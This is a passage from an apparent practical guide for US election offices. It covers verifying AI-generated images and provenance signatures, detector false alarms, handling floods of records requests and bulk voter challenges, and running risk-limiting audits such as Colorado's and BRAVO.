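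The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and let users inspect it, and, where feasible, they must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed disclosures by default. If the platforms comply, the signature on an election office's photograph should survive an upload much more often than it does now.

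The disclosure rule leaves out text. It covers a picture of a forged federal memo but not an AI-written letter or a forged spreadsheet of cast vote records. The law also does little to constrain a forger who uses a home-run generator that doesn't mark its output.

Early compliance was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a check of 13 companies, conducted with the human rights group WITNESS. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that correctly identified all the images made by the company's own generator.

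Many voters will ask a chatbot whether an image is real. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when the Brennan Center retested chatbots after the law took effect, they still failed to spot AI-made images, and that most of them weren't checking for the hidden labels. A chatbot that checks for its own company's mark can do well. In five tests by NewsGuard, Gemini recognised every image from Google's generator, even with the visible watermark removed, but ChatGPT missed 92 percent of the videos that NewsGuard had made with OpenAI's Sora.

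Chatbots also have trouble verifying genuine pictures. Columbia University's Tow Center asked seven of them to verify ten photojournalists' images of news events, and all seven failed to identify where the photographs came from, according to RNZ (2025). An election office should check a suspicious image by uploading it to the AI companies' own verification tools. A match is strong evidence that the company's system made or altered the file, but the lack of a match is inconclusive.

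### Detectors and false alarms

A detector needs no signature or watermark. Developers train it on many real and AI-made files, and it learns statistical traces that tend to distinguish the two. It gives a new file a score, such as an 80 percent chance of being synthetic. The traces change with each new generator, so a detector can fall out of date within months.

Detectors of AI-generated images can do much worse on images from newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free scored 98.9 percent on images from an old version of Stable Diffusion but 72.1 percent on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. None of the 12 detector versions compared reached 77 percent on GPT-Image-2.

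Detectors also do worse on the sort of picture an election office would receive. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated as evidence about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors tested did worse on this set than their own averages on older tests. For 37 percent of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. Most detectors also missed small edits to genuine photographs, which in an election case might be an altered label on a ballot box. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses with political deepfakes from social media. Paid tools did better than free ones, but all struggled, especially with video.

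Detectors can also mislabel real photographs. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic news photographs through five commercial detectors for NewsGuard. On average the tools called 13 percent of them AI-generated, and one tool did so for six of the 15. The two tools that made no such mistake were the worst at catching photographs the team had altered with AI to change their meaning, and one of those tools, Sightengine, caught five of 15. The five tools agreed on only ten of the 45 real and edited images. The sample is small and its images come from a war, but election photographs often share the low resolution and heavy compression that the tools' makers blamed for some of the errors.

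Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if few of the clips were fake. Suppose an office receives 1,000 clips during an election, 20 of them fake, and the detector catches 95 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. It will flag 19 of the 20 fakes and 49 of the 980 real clips, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 percent, will be right.

In general, a flagged clip is fake with probability *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all clips that are fake, *s* is the share of fakes the detector catches, and *f* is the share of real clips it wrongly flags. If half the clips were fake, 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. With the 13 percent false-alarm rate NewsGuard found and 20 fakes in every 1,000 clips, only about one alarm in eight would be correct, even if the detector still caught 19 of the 20.

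An office can reasonably use a detector to decide which clips to look at first. In the original example, a flagged clip is 14 times as likely to be fake as a clip picked at random. The office shouldn't publish the score as its reason for calling a clip fake, because a flagged clip is still more likely to be real than fake.

### Real recordings that people dismiss as fake

In 2026, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café after false rumours that an Iranian missile had killed him. Users ran the video through the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9 percent probability that AI had made it, and some presented the result as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues report that comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed the video was real. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the detector.

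Someone who doubts an election could do the same to a county's genuine footage of a sealed ballot room. Even without a faulty detector, they could make a trivial change to the county's photograph with an AI tool and repost it. The new version's record would correctly show that AI had altered it, and viewers might conclude that the whole scene was invented. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and suggest that checking tools should show where in the picture the edit occurred. The county may also be unable to get a mistaken label removed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when real content is labelled as AI-made.

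Election officials can also mistake a real recording for a fake, and it does more harm when they do. Suppose a party observer films an unlocked ballot cage. An AI detector gives the clip a score of 80 percent, and the county tells reporters that AI made it. If the cage really was unlocked, the county has accused an honest witness of forgery and concealed a lapse in the chain of custody. Staff should ask the observer for the original file and investigate the claim like any other before they comment on where the clip came from.

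### Whether labels change people's minds

Labels change what people believe, though not always in the right direction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises several experiments, including a comparison by Wittenberg and colleagues of labels that described how content was made and labels that warned it might mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, so warnings about misleading content were better suited to discouraging sharing.

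In another experiment, labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated with AI-made images. But they also made participants more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI-made images. Voters used to labels might therefore have put more trust in the staged videos of 2024, which would have had none. An office should avoid illustrating accurate notices with AI-made images, since the label could make people doubt the notice.

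Provenance labels carry a related risk. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that viewers may take a credible provenance record as proof that the content is true. A signature also helps only people who trust the signer, and better wording can't change that. The experiments tested labels on posts, not whether a voter who distrusts the county would believe a photograph it had signed.

### What an office should sign, publish and keep

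Arizona was an early test of signed election media. In January 2025 its secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, worked with Microsoft and the verification company Truepic to sign official photographs and display them on a public page, according to Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025). Fontes likened the signatures to "a blue checkmark for photos and videos", which may lead people to confuse an image's origin with its truth. The Carter Center has also tried phone tools that sign pictures as election observers take them (Electoral Integrity Project's *Content Credentialed Media in Election Observation Missions*).

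Golaszewski and colleagues report that one image from the Arizona pilot passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, which are a problem for signed files that must be kept for 22 months under the retention rule. C2PA recommends adding a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service certifies that the signed file existed at a particular time, so that checking software can accept the signature after the certificate has expired. An office should ask its supplier for timestamps and test an old file every few months.

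Official photographs, videos and notices are worth signing digitally if the state or a supplier can provide the tools. Notices are the easiest to sign, because PDF files have supported signatures since 2000. The signing key should stay with one or two named people, since anyone who steals it can issue convincing forgeries. Each notice should also give the web address of the original, for readers who see only a printout or a screenshot.

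Every office, however small, can publish its originals at one permanent web address, preferably on its .gov site. Each entry needs the full-size file, the date, the place and a sentence about what it shows. Staff should post pictures without AI enhancement. In NewsGuard's test, three of the five detectors flagged at least 80 percent of real photographs after an AI tool had only improved the lighting and blurred the background. Under California's rules, AI retouching beyond minor changes such as cropping also adds a hidden disclosure to a genuine picture.

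Chatbots may still give wrong answers after an office publishes an accurate original. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, questioned chatbots again after publishing a correction about fake images of Earth. Grok and one Gemini model then answered correctly, but two other Gemini models didn't.

Counting-room footage needs a different routine, because the office may have hundreds of hours of it and may have to protect ballot secrecy before releasing any. At the end of each day, a worker exports the original camera files to a separate drive and calculates a hash for each. Two people from different parties sign a printed list of the hashes, and the office posts it that night. The drive goes into locked storage under the same chain-of-custody rules as the ballots. Calculating the hashes takes a few commands on an ordinary computer and costs nothing.

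Suppose a clip appears the next week that seems to show a worker feeding the same stack of ballots through a scanner twice at 11:40 p.m. on election night. The clerk retrieves the file for that hour and recalculates its hash in front of observers from both parties. If the hash matches the list posted on election night, nobody has changed the file since then, and the observers can watch what the camera recorded at 11:40. A matching hash can't prove that the camera covered the whole room, or that nobody tampered with the file before the office hashed it. Posting the hashes the same night leaves very little time for tampering, and the cast vote records provide a separate check for a double count.

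The office should post instructions for both checks on the page that holds the originals. To check a signed file, a voter downloads it from that page and opens it in a free C2PA tool, which should show the county's name as the signer. To check footage, the voter calculates the hash of a released file and compares it with the one on the posted list. Both checks will fail on a copy from social media, even if nobody has tampered with it, because platforms compress videos and often remove the signature data. The page should tell voters to compare such a copy with the original by eye and give them a phone number to call if they find a difference.

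## Handling floods of records requests and voter challenges

An election office that posts its logs and footage will satisfy some doubters. Others will ask for records it hasn't posted, and they usually have a right to an answer. Every state has a public records law, which generally treats government documents as open unless a listed exemption covers them. Officials often call requests under these state laws FOIA requests, after the federal Freedom of Information Act, which covers only federal agencies.

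### Template campaigns before chatbots

Records requests to election offices rose steeply after the 2020 election. In Wake County, North Carolina, which includes Raleigh, they went from just over 50 in 2020 to 171 in 2022, according to PBS's *Public records requests create challenges for North Carolina’s election system, workers*. Law professor Rebecca Green's *FOIA-Flooded Elections* (2024) gives very similar figures from an official in the state: 16 requests in 2018, 60 in 2020 and 171 in 2022. Requests therefore roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, although a 2024 brief by Yoder and Tan for the Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit that works with election officials, reports a sevenfold rise in Wake County over the same period.

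Michigan's Bureau of Elections had spent 600 hours on records requests by September 2022, about three times as much as in the past, according to Axios' *Election deniers flood state elections bureau with records requests*. That is roughly 17 hours a week.

A single request can take far longer than the average. On November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, four activists in rural Surry County, North Carolina, spent hours passing their phone cameras over printed tapes from the voting machines used in 2020. Donald Trump had won the county by more than 51 percentage points. PBS reports that the elections director, Michella Huff, and her staff had spent 135 hours preparing the documents while also getting ready for the midterms. Yoder and Tan report that one request in Maricopa County, Arizona, kept nearly half the election office's staff busy for four days, sorting and scanning 20,000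 documents.

Many of these requests came from templates. At a 2022 summit hosted by Mike Lindell, a pillow manufacturer who promotes claims of election fraud, speakers explained how to request election records and handed out forms. Green describes offices receiving word-for-word copies, some with the county's name still left blank. The requests most often sought the cast vote record, because campaigners believed patterns in it would reveal tampering. Some officials didn't recognise the technical names in the requests, and when they asked for clarification, the requesters couldn't explain them either.

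County News' *Misinformation, frivolous record requests bog down election offices* (2022) reports that nearly all the records requests in Jackson County, Oregon, used the same or almost the same wording. The clerk, Chris Walker, had two and a half full-time staff to run an election with about 160,000 ballots. Requesters were rushing because the 22-month retention period for 2020 records was ending, just as offices were preparing for the midterms.

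Some officials compare these campaigns to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overloads a website with traffic. Green cautions that motives are hard to judge and that many requesters believe they are helping keep elections honest. She also notes that progressive groups have pressed election offices for records.

The campaigns continued into 2026. *How Election Deniers Are Using Public Records to Sow Doubt in California* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, draws on request logs that the nonprofit newsroom obtained from 13 California counties. True the Vote, a group that has long alleged mass voter fraud, had sent requests to at least four of the counties and told CalMatters that it had filed 250 nationwide. A spokesperson said the group wanted to document how officials were responding to one of President Trump's executive orders on elections, which is a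 legitimate subject for a records request. The story doesn't describe any of the requests as AI-written.

### What chatbots add

To write a good records request, a person needs to know what the record is called, which office holds it and which law applies. A chatbot can supply all of that in a minute. It also has little reason to refuse, because the request is lawful whatever the requester believes about the election. Yoder and Tan noted in 2024 that experts feared generative AI would worsen the floods, citing a WIRED article from that April.

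Better-drafted requests can help an office. A request for "the cast vote record for precinct 12, November 2026, with voter-identifying entries removed" takes less time to answer than one for "all data on the machines". The danger is a high volume of requests with varied wording, which can keep staff from noticing that they are answering the same question repeatedly.

The best measurement so far covers a federal agency, the Department of Education. David Cuillier, who studies public records at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had at least partly written 29 percent or more of the requests the department received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). Any such estimate depends on recognising AI-written text, which is difficult. Nobody seems to have published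 a similar count for an election office.

Local evidence is weaker. Albuquerque received more than 16,000 requests in a year, up 300 percent since 2017, and the Albuquerque Journal's *Public records in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that the city clerk suspects many repeat requesters are using AI. Chatbots can't explain the growth before 2022, and the clerk's suspicion doesn't establish how many requests involved AI.

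Requests unrelated to elections may matter more to small offices. Start-ups collect purchasing records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads. Newsroom America reports that two of these companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, SmartProcure used to write about once a year. It now writes quarterly, and other companies send more specific questions at least monthly. Where the clerk also runs the elections, answering these requests takes time from that work.

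### How a backlog grows

Suppose an election office receives about 3.3 records requests a week, the rate in Wake County in 2022. The other figures here are illustrative. Each request takes three hours, and staff can spend 20 hours a week on them, so ordinary requests take up about half the available time. If a campaign sends 60 identical requests, answering them one at a time adds 180 hours of work. With about ten hours a week to spare, the office needs about 18 weeks to catch up. If the batch arrived at the start of July, staff would still be working on it at the beginning of November.

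If the office instead spends three hours preparing one answer, publishes it, and spends six minutes replying to each of the 60 requesters, the work takes nine hours, which fits into one week's spare time. Few clerks would repeat the same search 60 times, but an office without a shared log can easily assign the same request to several people.

In general, the time to clear a flood is *E* / (*C* − *rh*) weeks, where *E* is the extra work in hours, *C* is the hours available each week, *r* is the number of ordinary requests arriving each week, and *h* is the hours each one takes. This time rises steeply as *r* increases. If ordinary requests rise from 3.3 to five a week, the same 180 hours of extra work take 36 weeks to clear. At six a week they take 90 weeks, and from about 6.7 a week the office never catches up. A steady rise in AI-drafted requests could therefore do more harm than a single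 campaign, because it uses up the hours the office would need to recover from one.

Grouping still works when duplicate requests are worded differently. If software reworded all 60 requests so that a clerk needed 20 minutes to recognize that each one sought the same file, the total would be 23 hours, a little over two weeks of spare time. Grouping fails only when the requests seek different records.

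### From the log to the reply

Managing a flood of requests starts with a single log that shows when each request arrived, what it seeks, when the answer is due and who is handling it. Thirty-eight states set time limits, according to Green, and in 18 of them the limit is five days or less. Votebeat's *Records requests are good, but the torrent flowing into election offices* reports that many counties had no tracking system. North Carolina's state board pays about $8,300 a year for tracking software, but a spreadsheet is enough for a small county. Staff should keep comments in the log neutral, because people can request the log too, as CalMatters did.

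Some letters to election offices are not records requests. In March 2026 a group that wants to create a new state wrote to San Luis Obispo County as part of a campaign for every California clerk and sheriff to retain and investigate election records. The clerk, Elaina Cano, replied publicly that the letter gave no specific evidence of any violation, according to New Times, a local newspaper. In April the California Secretary of State (2026) advised counties that a demand to keep listed documents doesn't count as a request under the state's records law. According to MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington State's local governments, an office there may also decline a request for information rather than records. A worried voter's question still deserves a short reply.

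Staff then group the requests by the record sought, even when the wording differs. PBS reports that Buncombe County, North Carolina, uses software that combines duplicates. In *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated records cases for journalists, classes sorting requests, removing duplicates and acknowledging receipt as low-risk jobs for AI because mistakes there do little damage. To catch requests put in the wrong group, an office can end each reply by inviting the requester to write back if the linked file isn't the right one.

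Publishing records before anyone requests them saves the most time. Likely candidates include precinct results, equipment test reports, contracts and, where state law allows, cast vote records. People outside the office also use cast vote records to follow audits. Green reports that an official in Dane County, Wisconsin, posted ballot images to reduce requests. As with voter lists, each file needs a plain explanation, since misreadings lead to more requests. PBS describes activists who misread a clause in an Oregon software contract. The clause allowed manual data entry in some cases, but they claimed it let officials change vote totals.

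Staff must remove legally protected information before publishing records. A cast vote record doesn't name the voter, but if only one person in a precinct used a particular type of ballot, the record could reveal how that person voted. Staff should decide each redaction once, write down the reason and have a colleague check the result. They should send everyone the same version, because requesters who receive different redactions may reasonably ask what the office is hiding.

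AI can help search for records and make a first pass at redaction before a person verifies the work, as Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) describes. Almost 20 percent of federal agencies already use some form of machine learning or AI to process requests, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026). A missed redaction could put a worker's home address online, so a person should read every page before release.

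For large requests, the clerk should send the requester a time estimate and offer something quicker, such as one precinct's records now and the rest in stages. The estimate should allow for finding the records, checking exemptions and, in some cases, notifying other people whose information appears in the records. It should also be honest, because a requester who is told eight weeks and gets the records in two days will distrust the next estimate.

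Fees must follow state law. In Washington, statute sets what agencies may charge, and the charges apply to all requesters, according to the Washington State Attorney General (2025). An office that answers 60 people with one three-hour search shouldn't bill each of them for three hours. Fees also recover little money. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recoup less than 5 percent of what commercial requests cost them, Newsroom America reports.

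A refusal should name the exemption or rule that applies and explain how to appeal. A request's hostile tone, obvious use of a template or signs of AI drafting are not legal grounds for refusing it. Pennsylvania agencies must presume that records are public and respond within five days, and requesters can appeal to a state office for free, according to *Right-To-Know In PA During The Age Of AI* (2026). That office expects about 6,000 appeals in 2026, twice as many as in 2021, so a careless refusal may take the county more time than an answer would have.

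### The case for open records

Records requests have exposed real problems, and journalists depend on them. Votebeat reported on overwhelmed offices by requesting records from every county in Arizona and from large counties elsewhere. Jim Womack, whose North Carolina Election Integrity Team has worked to file requests in 80 of the state's 100 counties, told PBS that the aim was accountability and residents have a clear legal right to the records. He accused officials of "hubris" for thinking the public doesn't need the details. He also said that requests about voter lists had helped uncover illegal votes. Federal prosecutors charged 19 noncitizens in the state with voting illegally in 2018 and another 19 in 2020. Those numbers are too small to change any result, but officials who say illegal votes never happen are wrong.

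Lucas County's uncounted ballots and Wyandot County's test votes show why outsiders need numbers they can check. Secrecy would also look worse because officials have spent several years assuring the public that every step leaves a record.

Records can also be misused. In 2026 the sheriff of Riverside County, California, seized 650,000 ballots based on an activist group's questionable findings, CalMatters reports. David Becker of the Center for Election Innovation & Research told PBS that some officials have stopped meeting colleagues and researchers because they fear that someone will request their emails and present an invitation as evidence of a conspiracy.

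Ginny LaRoe of the First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, thinks restricting access to records would be the wrong response to misinformation. "That’s when we need greater transparency and more access to public records," she said in *They made misleading election claims. Now they’re targeting CA counties* (Sabalow, 2026). Her argument is strong for records that an office can publish once, but weaker for searches through years of emails, because each new request needs new work.

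Election officials mostly oppose harsh penalties for burdensome records requests. Kimball's *Unduly Burdensome Public Records Requests and their Effects on Local Election Officials* reports their answers to questions in the 2024 survey by Gronke and colleagues. Sixty-two percent said such requests significantly impeded their work, but bans, fines and outright denials drew the most opposition of the nine remedies listed. Seventy-seven percent supported better technology.

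Kimball concludes that officials prefer openness to punishment, but some of the figures don't fit that conclusion well. Extra fees for burdensome requests were the most popular remedy, with 83 percent support, and several officials described fees in interviews as a deterrent. One said that people who receive a bill "pretty quickly back off". Fees used this way deter a retired voter with a fair question more than a national group with donors. Only 48 percent of officials supported posting common records in advance, while 39 percent were neutral. Officials who felt overwhelmed were also more likely to favour bans and fines, so reducing their workload may protect access better than arguing about principles.

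### What states let offices do

Yoder and Tan compared state laws and bills as of June 2024, and Newsroom America and Columbia Journalism Review describe other measures. The main approaches have different weaknesses.

| Approach | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central processing | Washington's secretary of state, not its 39 counties, answers requests for records from the statewide voter database | Counties still handle requests for ballots, logs and emails |
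| Public databases | New Jersey requires agencies to post records online where feasible, and lets officials direct requesters there | Somebody has to build the site and keep it up to date |
| Longer deadlines | Colorado county officials may take up to 20 working days, not three, for records that aren't readily available, from 60 days before an election until certification | Honest requesters may wait until after the vote |
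| Rules on clarity | Alabama officials need not answer requests that are vague, too broad or unreasonable in scope | An official may call an awkward request vague, and a chatbot can easily make a hostile one precise |
| Vexatious-requester rules | Connecticut lets officials ignore some requesters for up to a year | A campaign can use many people who each ask once |
| Limits on outsiders and data collectors | Indiana lets agencies charge out-of-state requesters, put residents first and refuse suspected data scraping | The rules may also catch out-of-state reporters and researchers |

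Colorado's approach suits the weeks before an election because it delays the response without removing the right to the record. On the illustrative figures above, staff could not meet a deadline of 20 working days if they handled 60 identical requests separately, but could easily meet it if they grouped them.

Vexatious-requester rules have proved weaker than they sound. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Connecticut agency has rarely applied its rule. Tennessee officials could ask a court to bar someone from making requests for up to a year, but they had to prove intent to disrupt government, and the power expired in July 2025. When a dispute reaches court, a litigant can also be sanctioned, as in Pennsylvania, where one had to pay $1,000 for frivolous, bad-faith motions in a case against a borough. County commissioners there want clearer standards for overly broad or vexatious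 requests, while transparency groups want easier access, according to WPSU (2026).

Washington's rule on automated requests seems closest to the AI problem. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 42.56.080* lets an agency deny a "bot request", meaning one it reasonably believes a computer program or script generated automatically. The request must be one of several that the same requester sent to the agency within 24 hours, and the agency must establish that answering them would cause excessive interference with its other essential functions.

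An office could therefore refuse requests from a person whose script sends 200 overnight, but not from sixty people who each send one chatbot-written letter, or from someone who sends one a day. The legislature wrote the rule in 2017, before modern chatbots, and a court might not consider a letter automatically generated if a person requested it from a chatbot, read it and sent it. An office that wants to use the rule should save the requests' arrival times and record which election tasks staff had to postpone.

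In 2026, California declared that AI systems are not members of the public, who hold the right to request records. The law should help against a program that files in its own name, but a resident who signs a letter drafted by a chatbot is still a member of the public, so a clerk should answer it. Some agencies have added captchas, tests meant to distinguish people from programs, to their request portals. Captchas slow down crude scripts, but offices that use them should also accept requests by post or phone from people who can't complete the test.

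### Bulk voter challenges

Most states let private citizens challenge a registered voter's eligibility, usually on the grounds that the voter has died, moved or registered twice, or isn't a citizen. Software makes it practical to challenge thousands of people at once by comparing the voter list with change-of-address, property or other records and flagging the differences. It may also fill in the forms. Activists have used tools such as True the Vote's IV3 and EagleAI. Matching lists doesn't require much artificial intelligence, but chatbots make it easier because someone who can't program can now ask for a script that does the comparison.

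Grouping helps much less with voter challenges than with records requests. Sixty people can receive the same cast vote record, but 600 challenged voters each have their own history and may each be entitled to a notice and a hearing. If every challenge takes half an hour, 600 of them would take 300 hours, or 30 weeks for the office in the earlier illustration, which has ten spare hours a week.

Matching errors are common because many people share names. Suppose a state has 200 voters called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years. They form 19,900 possible pairs, and about one of those pairs will share a full date of birth by chance. Public voter lists often give only the year of birth. Around 400 pairs will share a birth year, so a program that treats a match on name and birth year as a duplicate registration will be wrong nearly every time.

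Studies of real voter lists also show that checks meant to catch invalid registrations can flag legitimate voters. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) examined a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations in different states that share a name and date of birth, and estimated that it could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) studied people in Wisconsin whom official data had flagged as having probably moved. At least 4 percent of them later voted at the address where they were registered, and members of minority groups were twice as likely as white voters to do so. The true error rate is probably higher, because that count leaves out people who hadn't moved but didn't vote.

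Before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, True the Vote organised challenges to more than 250,000 registrations. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that the effort did not amount to illegal voter intimidation, but found that the list "utterly lacked reliability". CalMatters reports that a law firm that requested records from California counties before the 2026 election had once admitted falsely accusing thousands of voters of being noncitizens. A long list can look like strong evidence when nobody has checked the names, as with the federal figures on suspected noncitizens in Pennsylvania and Nevada.

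The federal National Voter Registration Act of 1993 limits what an office may do with such a list. Officials can't cancel a registration because of a suspected move unless the voter confirms it in writing, or fails to answer a notice and then doesn't vote in two federal general elections. States must also finish any systematic programme to remove ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election. Officials may still remove people who ask to leave the list, have died, or have lost the right to vote through a criminal conviction, and they can act on evidence about an individual. Six states, including Wisconsin, are exempt from the act.

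The 90-day limit can apply when private citizens supply the names. A federal judge ruled in 2018 that North Carolina counties broke the law by cancelling thousands of registrations in the months before the 2016 election, after a few people used returned mail to challenge them in bulk. It is less clear whether the limit covers removals of suspected noncitizens. In October 2024 the Supreme Court let Virginia continue removing people from its list during a lawsuit, after lower courts ordered the state to restore about 1,600 registrations. The justices gave no reasons, so a county lawyer can't tell how far that order extends.

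A clerk who receives a bulk challenge should log it and check whether state law allows the challenger to file it in that form. Staff then sort the names by the reason given. The office often has information that challengers lack, such as full dates of birth, driver's licence numbers and recent signatures, which quickly eliminates many false matches. If real doubt remains about a voter, the office sends them a notice with a phone number and keeps them registered until it has followed every step the law requires. If the list arrives inside the 90-day period, the clerk can explain in writing that systematic removals must wait, but still examine specific evidence about individual voters.

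Some challengers will be right. Voter lists always include some people who have moved away, because federal rules make removal slow, and a neighbour may know about a death before the state does. A clerk who dismisses a list of challenges unread may miss those cases, and the challenger will then have a fair complaint. If the office replies with the number of names checked, the number removed and the reason for keeping the others, challengers can test its answer. The office can post most of this on its website without naming any voter.

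## Running a risk-limiting audit and reading its result

Even after an election office has answered its records requests and checked every challenged name, people may still suspect that the machines miscounted. The office can address that suspicion with a *risk-limiting audit*, in which people check randomly drawn paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. The number of ballots they check depends on how close the contest was and what they find. They may need only a few dozen ballots in a landslide but all of them in a near tie.

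### From the storeroom to the draw

Colorado was the first state to require risk-limiting audits. Lawmakers passed the law in 2009, but the technology took years to develop, and the first audit came in November 2017, according to the Durango Herald. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the steps in enough detail for another state to copy.

The work starts with the paper. Counties keep scanned ballots in sealed containers, in the batches and the order in which workers scanned them, with an unbroken custody record for each container. They then list the ballots in a *manifest*, which gives the scanner, the number of ballot cards and the storage container for every batch. (A card is one sheet of paper, and a long ballot may take two.)

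The county has to compile the manifest independently of the voting system. If staff copied the figures from the scanner's log, a batch missing from the log would be missing from the manifest too. Before the audit, each county must check that it has exactly one cast vote record for every card in the manifest, and that the records add up to the reported totals. This check would probably have exposed the uncounted ballots in Lucas County, Ohio, before auditors drew any ballots.

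By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, the county uploads the manifest and the cast vote records to the state, each with a hash that would expose any later change. The county has to commit to its records before the draw because an insider who knew which ballots the auditors would examine could correct the records for those ballots and leave false ones everywhere else.

The same hash helps against forgery, because an altered spreadsheet of cast vote records won't match it. But after the deadline for recounts, Colorado counties remove votes that could identify a particular voter, so the version they release may have a different hash from the one they audited. An office that publishes both hashes and explains the difference will keep honest sceptics from mistaking the change for tampering.

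The state must announce the risk limit at least 32 days before election day. For audits that compare ballots with cast vote records, the limit can't exceed 5 percent for statewide contests or 10 percent for countywide ones. By the Friday after the election, the state chooses the *target contests*, the contests the audit must confirm to within that limit.

On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll ten-sided dice at an open meeting until they have a number of at least 20 digits, called the *seed*. At the roll after the June primary, people dropped dice of several colours into a clear plastic tower and read out each digit, and a staff member repeated it (Colorado Sun, 2026). Software combines the seed with a counter, runs the result through a hash function and converts the output into a position in the manifest. Anyone with the seed and the manifest can repeat the calculation and get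 the same list of ballots, but nobody could have predicted the list before the roll.

County staff then fetch the ballots while at least two audit board members from different parties watch, or the members fetch them themselves. They first check the seals on the containers against the custody log. In Boulder County the scanner prints a number on each ballot, so the ballot marked 103-3-48 is the 48th card in batch 3 from scanner 103. The board reads the marks and enters them into the state's software, which compares them with the cast vote record. If workers copied a damaged ballot onto a clean one for scanning, the board reads the damaged original, so the audit also checks the copying. Boulder made 896 copies in June, some to replace damaged ballots and others for different reasons, such as ballots from military and overseas voters. When board members can't agree on what a voter meant, they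 record the disagreement.

Sometimes a ballot on the list can't be found. An early design, *SOBA* (2011), treats the missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up in every contest it should have contained. This is harsh on an office that has only misfiled a sheet, but it prevents anyone from hiding an error by losing the ballot.

If the sample doesn't satisfy the risk limit, the state keeps drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. If a full hand count shows a different winner, its result replaces the reported outcome. Officials may stop sampling and switch to a full hand count at any point. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) explains that anything that makes a full hand count more likely can't increase the risk.

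### What the risk limit means

The *risk limit* is the largest chance that an audit would let a wrong outcome stand. With a 5 percent limit, if the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of ending in a full hand count that corrects the result.

People often misread a 5 percent risk limit as a 5 percent chance that an audited result is wrong. If the machines named the wrong winner in ten of 1,000 audited contests, the audits would miss at most 0.5 wrong results on average, so at most about one in 2,000 of the results that passed would be wrong. If the machines named the wrong winner in all 1,000, up to 50 results would pass on average, and all of them would be wrong. The risk limit caps the chance that an audit misses a wrong outcome, but it doesn't measure how often wrong outcomes occur.

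Here, "outcome" means who won. An election can pass the audit even if the reported total is off by a few dozen votes, and passing doesn't certify that the machines are accurate in general. The guarantee holds whatever caused an error, because a hack, a programming mistake and a badly printed ballot all show up as differences between the paper ballots and the reported votes. It does depend on having a complete and trustworthy set of paper ballots.

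### Ballot polling

In a *ballot-polling* audit, people draw ballots at random and tally them, much as an opinion pollster samples voters. The method requires the reported totals but no cast vote records, so it suits older equipment. The best-known version is BRAVO, which Lindeman and colleagues published in 2012.

BRAVO keeps a running number that starts at 1. The audit stops once the number exceeds 1 divided by the risk limit (20 at a 5 percent limit), as *RAIRE* (2019) describes. Let *s* be the winner's reported share of the votes cast for the top two candidates. Each sampled vote for the winner multiplies the number by 2*s*, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 2(1 − *s*). A blank ballot leaves it unchanged.

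In a contest with a reported result of 55 to 45, *s* is 0.55, so the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. If the first ten ballots split six to four for the winner, the number is 1.1 multiplied by itself six times and by 0.9 four times, or about 1.16, which is almost no evidence. If 600 ballots split exactly as reported, 330 to 270, the number reaches 20.2 and the audit can stop.

The threshold of 20 limits the chance of confirming a wrong result to at most one in 20. In an exact tie, each sampled vote is equally likely to go either way, so the average multiplier is half of 2*s* plus half of 2(1 − *s*), which is exactly 1. The running number then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If the reported winner actually trailed, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even smaller. Auditors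 can therefore check the number after every ballot and stop whenever it passes 20, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

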